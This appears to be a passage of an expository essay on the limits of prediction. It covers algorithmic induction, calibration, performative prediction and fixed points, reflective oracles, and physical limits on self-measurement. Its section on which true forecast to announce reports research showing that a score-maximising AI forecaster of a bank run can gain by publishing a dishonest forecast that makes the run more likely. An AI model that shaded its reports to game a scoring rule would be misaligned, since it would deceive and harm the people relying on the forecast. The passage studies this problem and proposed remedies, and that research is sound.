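Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, also allowed programs that may get stuck. A computer can list these programs, but Sterkenburg explains that it can only approximate the resulting forecasts, and that the approximations may get worse before they get better. Anyone who has to give a forecast must therefore decide when to stop approximating. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, which can no longer learn every computable sequence. Otherwise, a machine cannot carry out the method.

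Giving the predictor an oracle for the halting problem would not help either, because an adversary with the same oracle could use the same argument. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. This is convincing if a method has to be something one can follow, but without that requirement the simple average already works.

### How powerful must the adversary be?

The computer scientist Shane Legg measured the adversary in two ways, by the length of its program and by its running time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that answer 0 or 1, so Putnam's adversary can make every answer wrong. The adversary's program consists of the predictor's program and a short instruction to reverse its output. If K stands for the length of the shortest program for something, then

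K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the predictor.

A powerful predictor therefore cannot be simple. If a predictor can learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, then the sequence that defeats it needs a program of more than n bits. The predictor's own program must then be longer than n − c bits.

Legg shows that predictors only slightly longer than this exist. One runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side and bases its forecasts on one that agrees with the data. It must be given the number of these programs that keep producing output forever, which no general method can calculate. He also proves that any consistent formal system has a limit, probably around n = 1,000, beyond which it cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability.

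These results concern predictors that must learn all sequences up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and is all zeros after that, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right about every bit after the first million.

Legg's result about running time is more encouraging, because it shows that one short program can learn to predict every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next.

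Putnam's adversary can defeat this predictor too, but only with a sequence that takes even longer to generate. After 50 bits, the predictor runs about 2⁵¹ programs for up to 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all, and an adversary that simulates it has to do the same work. No program could keep producing the defeating sequence within 2ⁿ steps per bit, because the predictor would then learn it. Legg calls the sequences that only complex predictors can learn "practically impossible to compute", and an adversary made of ordinary hardware could not generate them for long.

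### Does it help to randomise?

The adversary works by computing the forecast, so tossing a coin that the adversary cannot predict gives the predictor some protection, but not much when the forecasts are single bits. Legg points out that the adversary can estimate how likely the predictor is to say 1, then output whichever bit the predictor is less likely to say. The coin therefore raises the predictor's chance of being right from zero to not much above one half, which is little better than guessing.

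Randomising helps much more with calibration, the property that events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. For t days of rain forecasts, the usual score is

C = Σ (n_q/t) · (r_q − q)²,

where n_q is the number of days on which the forecast was q, and r_q is the fraction of those days on which it rained. A forecaster is calibrated if C approaches zero as the days go on. Political experts often fail without any adversary. In a study by Philip Tetlock, optimists gave a probability of 65% to favourable developments that happened only 15% of the time.

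The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who revises probabilities consistently must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that this certainty can be misplaced. Suppose that when the forecast is x, the probability of rain is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is higher. No forecast then matches the true probability. It rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. So every forecaster that does not randomise is miscalibrated for some possible weather.

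Such weather is common in one mathematical sense. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that for every forecasting system, the sequences on which it is calibrated are topologically rare. A topologically rare set can still have probability 1. For example, a forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated with probability 1, even though Belot's theorem applies to that forecaster too.

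In 1998 Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence. Their later paper, Foster and Vohra (2011), *Calibration*, gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version, which treats forecasting as a game against nature:

1. Nature chooses which days are wet. The forecaster chooses a rule for turning past weather into one of the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, and loses an amount equal to C.
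2. Suppose nature had to announce its plan first, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of the allowed forecasts. Over enough days, the expected score would be at most 1/k.
3. There are finitely many strategies, and the forecaster's loss is nature's gain. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster can do equally well without hearing the plan, provided that the forecaster may randomise. So some randomised rule keeps the expected score at or below 1/k whatever the weather does.

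Nature may know this rule and react to earlier forecasts. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual adversary as one that sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. The forecaster therefore needs to keep only today's draw secret, and only until today's weather is settled.

### Calibration without foresight

A calibrated forecaster may know very little. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who gets every day right. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is not calibrated, although those forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

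Stricter checks, such as looking at odd and even days separately, can expose the forecaster who always says 50%. Foster and Vohra report that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy every such check that a Turing machine could carry out. If the weather alternated daily, this forecaster would have to learn the pattern. But the guarantee is only that past forecasts will eventually agree with past weather, so the next forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities.

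The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a theorem about forecasting tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would nearly always pass such a test, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can nearly always pass it too by randomising their forecasts in the right way, so passing doesn't prove foresight.

### What a weaker opponent can do

If no information about a forecast leaks, an opponent has to reproduce the predictor's calculation to be sure of defying it. In the ten-step race, that takes ten times as many steps as the predictor uses, so a much weaker opponent usually cannot do it. For example, a person with a notebook cannot simulate a supercomputer to defy its sealed forecast.

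A secret forecast may still be easy to guess. A weather centre may need a vast calculation to predict tomorrow's temperature, but anyone can guess that it expects July to be warmer than January. If a predictor's conclusion about a person is equally obvious, that person can do the opposite without simulating anything.

A predictor that acts on its forecasts also reveals them, as the insurance agent did. Scriven gives the example of a limited war in which one side has secret information that lets it predict the other's moves. Each time it uses the information, the enemy may realise that it is being predicted and change its methods. He advises the predictor to wait to use the information until the gain will be very large.

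A weaker opponent can also choose at random, and it can add to its options. In one of Scriven's examples from the Cold War, the Soviet Union chooses at random between bombing New York and Los Angeles. If the United States puts all its defences around one city, it has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there, and so a 37.5% chance overall. If the Soviet Union adds three more cities, the overall chance falls to 15%. The Soviet Union does not need to simulate the American planners, but its choice has to be truly unpredictable. Dice would work against most opponents, but not against one that could calculate how they will land, so Scriven suggests a quantum randomiser.

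## Can a published forecast still come true?

A published forecast can still come true after people react to it, as long as their reaction changes gradually with the forecast. The forecaster has to choose a number that will be right once everyone has read it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

Economists worried about this problem well before philosophers discussed machines that act contrary to predictions. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant more of it and bring the price down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction could prove correct if people believed it, and Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts that year. They used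 fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct forecast exists. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that they did not explain how to find it efficiently.

### Why some forecast must be right

Let p be the share of the vote that a forecaster announces for a candidate, and v(p) the share the candidate gets once voters have seen the forecast. Both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if v(p) = p. Suppose v is continuous, so that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, and let g(p) = v(p) − p be the gap between the result and the forecast.

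1. If the forecast is 0, the gap is v(0), which cannot be negative.
2. If the forecast is 1, the gap is v(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
3. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere on the way. This is the intermediate value theorem. Where the gap is zero, v(p) = p.

On a graph, v is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it has to touch the diagonal.

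Many forecasts consist of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties. The proof for these forecasts uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, according to which every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The possible probability forecasts for any finite number of outcomes form a closed, bounded, convex set. The theorem does not apply to the box with two lights because the box accepts only two forecasts, with nothing in between.

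The proof assumes that the result varies continuously, but votes come in whole numbers. This makes little difference in a large election. Suppose there are a million voters, and changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than ten. The gap between the result and the forecast then changes by at most eleven votes at each step. Where the gap goes from positive to negative, one of the two neighbouring forecasts must be within five votes of the result.

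Jordan (1980) found a more serious limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In a model of trading under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, so the 1954 theorem does not settle whether a published market forecast can come true.

### An election

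Suppose that v(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. The candidate would get 70% of the vote if the forecast gave her nothing and 30% if it gave her everything, perhaps because her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. A correct forecast must satisfy

p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5. If the forecaster announces 50%, she gets 50%.

A forecaster who does not know the formula might start with 0.8 and then announce whatever result the last forecast would have produced.

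| Forecast | Result | Distance of the result from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0.38 | 0.548 | 0.048 |
| 0.548 | 0.481 | 0.019 |
| 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.008 |

Each correction overshoots, but the error is 40% as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 0.5. If the forecaster knows that the relation is a straight line, two results are enough to determine it, and the third forecast can be exactly right.

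Repeatedly correcting a forecast can fail even when a correct forecast exists. Imagine that a forecast of 0.5 would come true, but that near 0.5, each one-point change in the forecast moves the result 1.5 points in the opposite direction. A forecast of 0.52 would then give a result of 0.47. Announcing 0.47 would give 0.545, and announcing 0.545 would give 0.4325, so each correction would move the forecast further from 0.5.

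Some voters prefer to back a winner. If v(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, a higher forecast brings the candidate more votes, and 0.5 is again the fixed point. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether front-runners usually gain or lose support, and the answer may depend on the country and the kind of election. The existence proof holds in both cases, but a pollster who does not know which way voters will react cannot calculate the right number.

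### A device with a threshold

The proof fails for a device that reads an announced probability and acts exactly when that probability is below one half. The device either acts or doesn't, so a correct forecast would have to be 0 or 1. But it acts if the forecaster announces 0 and does nothing if the forecaster announces 1, so both forecasts are wrong. The curve jumps across the diagonal at one half without touching it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this kind, in which a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake alternates between 1 and 0 without end.

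A slightly unreliable sensor is enough to create a fixed point. Suppose the device misreads the forecast by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Between 0.49 and 0.51, the probability that it acts is then

r(p) = (0.51 − p)/0.02,

which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. At p = 0.5 it equals 0.5, so the forecast "50%" is correct. In the same way, a version of Ismael's box that accepted probabilities and had a noisy sensor could receive a true forecast.

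The forecast is calibrated but gives no information about whether the device will act on any one occasion, like a constant 50% chance of rain when wet and dry days alternate. An external predictor that knew the sensor's error in advance could predict exactly what the device would do. The forecaster also has to announce a probability almost exactly at the fixed point. A forecast of 0.501 lowers the probability of action to 0.45, and announcing 0.45 makes the device certain to act.

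### Calibration without a fixed point

Thresholds are common in practice. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of, say, graduating falls below a fixed cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast across the cutoff can then abruptly change a student's prospects.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still be approximately calibrated, whatever the relation between forecasts and outcomes, and can learn to do this efficiently from experience. One method he uses is an algorithm called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. In its simplest form, it works like this:

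1. For every possible forecast p, add up the past errors, outcome minus forecast, giving more weight to past forecasts that were close to p.
2. A positive total at p means that forecasts like p have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high.
3. If the total at 1 is zero or positive, announce 1. Otherwise, if the total at 0 is zero or negative, announce 0. In all other cases the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between. Announce that value.

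The third step applies the intermediate value theorem again, this time to the forecaster's own record. The forecaster chooses the weights and can make them continuous, so the world's response to a forecast doesn't have to be continuous. To get a single forecasting method from n rounds of experience, Perdomo keeps the rule from every round and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth.

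With the original threshold device, forecasts below one half always turn out too low and the rest always turn out too high. These errors push the algorithm towards one half, so its forecasts land sometimes just below it and sometimes just above. The device reads each forecast after any random draw, so the algorithm lacks the secrecy that protected the randomising weather forecaster. Calibration survives because the tests treat 0.4999 and 0.5 as nearly the same forecast, even though the device always acts after 0.4999 and never after 0.5.

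Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecast may be of little use. In his example, the chance of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. Switching evenly between one half and a number just above it gives calibrated forecasts, but their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. Announcing 0 every time would almost prevent the event, leaving it a 1% chance. That forecast would be slightly wrong, but its average squared error would be only 0.01.

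### Models that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues studied the same problem in machine learning in 2020, calling it "performative prediction". Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The bank's next set of data therefore depends on its model as well as its customers, and a model trained on that data may make different predictions.

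Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when the bank uses that model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Here argmin means the value of θ that minimizes the average penalty. Once the bank uses a stable model and people have reacted, no other parameters would fit the resulting data better. If the bank retrains the model on those data, it gets the same model.

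Retraining works like the repeated correction in the election. The bank uses θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and takes the parameters that fit those data best as θₜ₊₁. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

A change of size d in the parameters moves the distribution of cases by at most εd, so ε limits how strongly the world reacts. β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change when the parameters or the data change. γ is the penalty's minimum upward curvature, so a large γ means a sharply defined best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

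The election meets this condition. If the penalty is the squared error (y − θ)², then β and γ are both 2. The result moves by 0.4 for each unit of change in the forecast, so ε = 0.4 and the factor εβ/γ is also 0.4, as in the table.

If ε is too large, or the penalty lacks either of the two properties, retraining may never settle. A stable model can still exist, just as a correct forecast still existed for the election with the steeper reaction.

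Later work has weakened these conditions. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. This reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and it was faster in their experiments. For yes-or-no outcomes, the calibrated forecasters in Perdomo's 2025 paper are stable under the squared error even if the world reacts in jumps, provided that they may randomise and that their forecasts affect only the outcome and not the other facts about each case. For ordinary retraining, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the original conditions fails. Even when they all hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the infinite limit, so in practice people stop once the updates are small enough.

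A stable model need not have the smallest error. In an example from the 2020 paper, with numbers filled in, a forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + θ for some event, and the true probability is then 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable choice is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75% and the expected squared error is 0.1875. With θ = 1/3, the forecast is about 83% and the true probability about 77%, but the expected squared error falls to 0.183. The second forecast overstates the probability, but it also makes the event more likely and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the smallest error, after people have reacted to it, "performatively optimal". They prove that it must be close to every stable model when the world reacts only weakly and the penalty for errors is well behaved.

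### Matching pennies

Two programs that try to predict each other run into the same circularity. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first were going to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails. But the first would predict that too and switch to tails. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly and playing to win. If each runs the other's program to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes.

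An oracle for the halting problem does not help, because the players can use it too, and it cannot in general predict programs that use it.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can, because it is allowed to answer some questions at random. A program can ask it, "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than q?" M may itself consult the same oracle. If M always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

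- If the probability is greater than q, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than q, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random.

A program can try to defeat the oracle by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make 1 − a equal to 0. If 1 − a were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make 1 − a equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer yes half the time.

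The random answers have the same effect as the noise in the device's sensor. Without them, the oracle's answer would jump from "always no" to "always yes" as the probability passed q. The third rule fills this gap by allowing any mixture of the two answers at q. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a range of values at a single point. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by using a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities, which they need because the oracle has to be consistent about every program at once.

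Matching pennies now has a solution. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player does better with heads if b is greater than one half, so it asks the oracle whether that is true and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second does better with heads if a is less than one half, and uses the oracle in the same way. If b were greater than one half, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and b would be 0. If b were less than one half, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and b would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b is one half, and by the same reasoning so is a.

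Each player knows the other's exact probabilities and still wins only half the time. Game theorists reach the same answer by assuming that players can randomise. They call it a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose their actions with a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

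### Agents in a world that contains them

These players know each other's programs. In most situations, agents have to learn what others will do while the others are learning about them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for this harder problem. Each agent's hypotheses must include the others' actual strategies, as with the self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study.

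If an agent extends its list of hypotheses to include another agent's strategy, its own best strategy may change. The other agent then has to extend its list, which may change its own best strategy. The lists need to be a kind of fixed point, meaning that they already contain the best strategies of the agents who use them. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that has this property and contains every strategy a computer can carry out. Within this class, they find strategies that come ever closer to an equilibrium, with probability approaching 1, in any computable game, even if the players do not know the rules at first.

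They also show that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle in a weak sense. It can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but it cannot determine how close the current guess is, so nobody who needs a forecast by a deadline could rely on its guesses.

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on a "reflective universal inductor", which averages over possible universes, including universes that contain agents who use the same inductor to make predictions. An oracle answers questions about the inductor's probabilities, while those probabilities depend on programs that consult the oracle. They prove that the oracle's answers and the probabilities can be consistent with each other. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor gives no weight to the missing outputs of programs that run forever. The tradeoff is that all agents must start with the same probabilities and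 can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

The arrangement may not be unique. If it isn't, agents with the same evidence and starting probabilities could make different predictions depending on which inductor they used.

Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. The forecast "everyone keeps left" comes true if both drivers believe it, and so does "everyone keeps right". A third consistent forecast is that each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. A reflective oracle gives one of these three forecasts, and the drivers can rely on it because both consult the same oracle. If they consulted different oracles, they could get different forecasts, and each could be certain of the other's choice and still crash.

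### Which true forecast to announce

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a less symmetrical case. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the announced probability is p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

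The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct forecasts once readers have reacted. A system that has calculated all three can choose which one to publish, and that choice determines whether the bank will probably survive.

If the forecast is corrected repeatedly, its starting value determines where it ends up. If the first forecast is below 60%, later ones drift down to 10%, and if it is above 60%, they drift up to 90%. Whoever sets the first forecast therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank is likely to survive or fail. There is only one fixed point, and so no such choice, whenever the reaction is weak enough that a change in the forecast always produces a change in the outcome that is smaller by at least some fixed proportion, as in the election.

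Rewarding accuracy does not favor the forecast that saves the bank either. At a fixed point p the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A dishonest forecast can score better than both. Announcing that a run is certain raises its true probability to 94.6% and lowers the expected squared error to 0.054. The best optimistic forecast, near 3%, has an error of about 0.078. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore also the one that makes a run most likely.

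Forecasters normally use proper scoring rules, under which an expert expects the best score by reporting their true beliefs. That guarantee assumes the report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point (a forecast that is still correct once published) in which a different forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

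A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggested that people may often be overconfident because, when confidence makes success more likely, the best degree of confidence is higher than the facts alone would justify. This guess is plausible, but the theorems are about forecasters who maximise a score and provide no evidence about human psychology.

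For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Another option is to retrain the system repeatedly, each time treating the latest data as given and not rewarding the system for changing them. They show that if this process converges, it reaches a fixed point, but in the bank example that could still be a forecast of 90%.

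*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters, in which one can gain only what another loses. An outcome that is easier for everyone to predict gives no forecaster an advantage, so forecasters have less reason to steer events toward it. But the newspaper still has to print a number, and its readers will still react to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could limit a forecaster that reports fixed points to questions with exactly one fixed point, which must also be desirable. To check that a question qualifies, someone would need to know how the public would react to every forecast the forecaster might give.

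## Could a predictor inside the universe collect and store the data it needs?

Laplace's demon would calculate from the complete state of the universe, but no predictor inside the universe can be sure of having that state. Some of the data cannot reach the predictor before the event they help to cause, and its memory is only one part of the universe it has to describe. Most predictions about particular things need only a small part of the data, though, so these limits often make little difference.

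### Is the list complete?

Ismael begins her 2019 argument with a universe that obeys Newton's laws. Suppose a predictor has a list of everything that has happened up to noon and wants to know whether a lamp will light a fraction of a second later. The list is not enough, because Newton's laws also allow a universe in which everything on the list happened but the force from one additional body keeps the lamp dark. To work out what the lamp will do, the predictor also needs the premise that nothing exists beyond what the list includes.

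According to Ismael, nobody inside the universe can learn that their list of facts is complete by collecting more facts. Each observation adds an item to the list, but there could always be one more. She notes that Laplace was careful to require that his intelligence know the situation of all the things that make up nature.

Dorst mentions a difficulty with this standard of knowledge. "There is no gold cube with a mass of more than 100 million kilograms" is also a claim about everything that exists, and no list of smaller cubes proves it, yet people may have good enough evidence to know it. Similarly, a predictor may have excellent evidence that it has missed nothing that could affect the lamp. Ismael's argument shows only that the predictor cannot deduce the lamp's behaviour from its observations.

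### What can arrive within an hour

In special relativity, a predictor cannot see part of the region it needs data from. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by things from which light, or something slower, could have reached it. The region of space and time containing those things is called the event's past light cone. If the laws are deterministic, a complete description of everything in the cone at a single time is enough to determine the event.

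For an event that will happen on Earth in one hour, the slice at the present moment is a ball with a radius of one light-hour, which is about 1.08 billion kilometres, or seven times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A predictor on Earth does not have the data for this ball. It sees the Sun as it was eight minutes ago and Jupiter as it was more than half an hour ago. Light leaving the edge of the ball now will take exactly one hour to reach Earth, so it will arrive at the same time as the event the predictor wanted to foresee.

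Using older data does not solve the problem. The event also depends on everything that was within 25 light-hours a day ago, but the predictor can have received information only from within 24 light-hours. The region it has no information from is a shell one light-hour thick, which makes up 11.5% of the volume within 25 light-hours. If the predictor instead uses data about conditions a year ago, the shell is only about 0.03% of the total volume, but it is still one light-hour thick.

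Ismael describes the missing data in two equivalent ways, as the contents of the shell or as everything that will cross the predictor's path between now and the event. This is why she calls the complete early state of the universe "information from the future".

Ismael also draws the stronger conclusion that events in the shell have not "already happened" in any objective sense. Relativity has no universal present, so observers who move differently disagree about whether such an event comes before or after the moment of prediction. On her account, although the state of all of space fixes the future, the events in a predictor's own past do not. The limit on prediction does not depend on this conclusion, because information from the shell has not yet reached the predictor.

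The argument depends on the size of the universe. Ismael uses the flat, infinite space of special relativity and leaves general relativity aside. In a small closed universe, light could have had time to reach the predictor from everywhere, and a slice from long enough ago would have no missing shell.

### Shielded systems

The missing shell matters less if the predictor only wants to know about something well protected. Suppose the lamp and its circuit are in a steel box at the bottom of a mine. Most things that could break the box travel much more slowly than light, so the predictor can see them before they arrive. An asteroid that will hit the mine in an hour at 30 kilometres per second is now about 108,000 kilometres away, and its light reaches the mine in about a third of a second.

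Anything that arrives without warning must travel at or near the speed of light. Rock and steel stop visible light and most cosmic rays. Neutrinos and gravitational waves pass through rock, but they also pass through the lamp with almost no effect. The predictor cannot rule out that an exceptionally violent burst of radiation is already on its way. The light-cone argument therefore rules out certainty, but the predictor can still estimate how rare such bursts are and be right about the lamp nearly every time.

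For the same reason, the argument does not explain why a predictor fails when it has to enter its forecast into Ismael's box with two lights. Missing data could explain occasional failures, but a box in the mine would defeat every forecast, including those made in hours when nothing unexpected arrived. Dorst makes a similar point about imprecise measurements. An engineer can build the device to turn on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so that small errors about the lever's position make no difference and the device still defeats the forecast.

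### A lucky guess

Dorst objects that a lucky guess at the complete state would do as well as knowledge. To support this, he imagines a universe like the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of squares. Each square is either occupied or empty, and its neighbours determine its state at the next step. The grid has edges, perhaps labelled "This is the edge of the universe." An agent living on the grid could visit every square, record its state at the time, and use the laws to work out the complete state at some past moment.

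The agent might be unable to prove that the labels are true. It would then have a true belief about the complete state without knowing that the belief was true. But a calculation gives the same result whether its starting data are known or merely believed.

Dorst then applies this to Ismael's Newtonian universe. An agent picks a past time t. It observes some things before t and calculates forwards, and observes others after t and calculates backwards. Eventually it has every particular fact about t, stops looking, and hopes that it has missed nothing. If it is right, it has the complete state at t, but its forecast of the box with two lights will still fail.

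Ismael could reply that, in relativity, the agent would have to guess about future events, but such guesses are sometimes correct, as when someone bets on the winning horse. Dorst's objection therefore shows that missing data cannot be the whole explanation of the paradox. It does not affect the separate conclusion that a predictor inside the universe cannot be certain it has the complete state.

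In 2019 Ismael also gave a second explanation, that the prediction is one of the causes of the event, and her later work puts this one first. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, separates three problems. In ignorance, an obstacle hides something that is there to be seen. In disturbance, checking a fact can change it, as when someone opens the fridge to see whether the light inside is on. In interference, nothing settles the fact independently of the prediction, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. She grants that interference makes no difference for most scientific purposes. Her 2019 examples of predictions it barely affects included who will win an Oscar and how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand.

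### Eight records for 1,024 states

Dorst sees no reason why the agent on the grid could not store everything it needs, since patterns in the Game of Life can be complex enough to work as universal Turing machines. But if the grid is finite, the agent cannot store a record of every square, because it is made of only some of the squares and so has fewer possible states than the whole grid.

A universe of ten squares, each occupied or empty, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If an agent uses three of the squares as its record, the record can take 2³ = 8 forms. The other seven squares can be in 2⁷ = 128 states, so each record occurs in 128 states of the universe. With N squares in the universe and m in the record, each record occurs in 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ states.

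If the agent uses each record to name one complete state, it can name at most eight of the 1,024. It may, as Dorst supposes, be lucky enough to be in one of those eight. In the other 1,016 states, more than 99% of the total, none of its possible records would name the right state.

Knowing the laws does not help. If the laws fix the past as well as the future, two different states never turn into the same one, so the 128 candidates for the present state lead to 128 different states an hour later.

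This count assumes that all 1,024 states are possible, but a regularity can make the number much smaller. Suppose the laws ensure that each of the other seven squares always matches a particular square in the record. Then only eight states are possible, and the record identifies each of them. In a less extreme case, only ten squares in a grid of a million are occupied. Twenty bits can give the position of one square, so 200 bits describe the whole grid. But the agent has to know that the remaining squares are empty, which is again the premise that there is nothing else.

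The agent also needs less memory to answer a coarse question. Its record has to separate only those states that give different answers, so a single bit can be enough for a yes-or-no question. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete classical description takes six numbers for each. Vastola points out in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (2020) that physicists successfully describe many gases with quantities such as temperature and pressure instead. He adds that the behaviour of rocks and balls hardly depends on the details of what quarks do.

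Vastola concludes that a demon inside the universe would have to work like a scientist, building models that leave most things out and answer a specific question to the required accuracy. It would also have to wait for distant data. A demon on Earth would need more than four years to measure the position of a particle in the Alpha Centauri system.

Some questions with short answers still require the agent to collect all the data. Whether the number of occupied squares is odd is a one-bit answer, and an agent could store a running result in a single square as it travelled. But a change in any square changes the answer, so the agent would have to visit every square and make no mistakes. A coarse question always saves memory, but it reduces the work of collecting data only when most of the details do not affect the answer.

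### Breuer's theorem

Counting shows how little a small record can capture. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer, however large, can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) argues that, in the classical case, an observer inside the universe cannot store the universe's full state because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (the independent quantities that make up a state) than the whole universe.

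1. Anything the observer has found out must make some difference to the observer's own physical state.
2. The whole contains more than the observer. It therefore has two states that differ somewhere outside the observer and are identical inside.
3. The observer is in exactly the same condition in both, and so cannot tell which of them is the actual one.

An observer that filled nine of the ten squares still could not tell apart two states that differed only in the tenth. The second step fails only if the laws tie every detail outside the observer to something inside it, as in the universe where seven squares match the record.

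One consequence, Breuer shows, is that an observer cannot measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between itself and something else. These are the quantum correlations between separated systems that the three physicists described in 1935.

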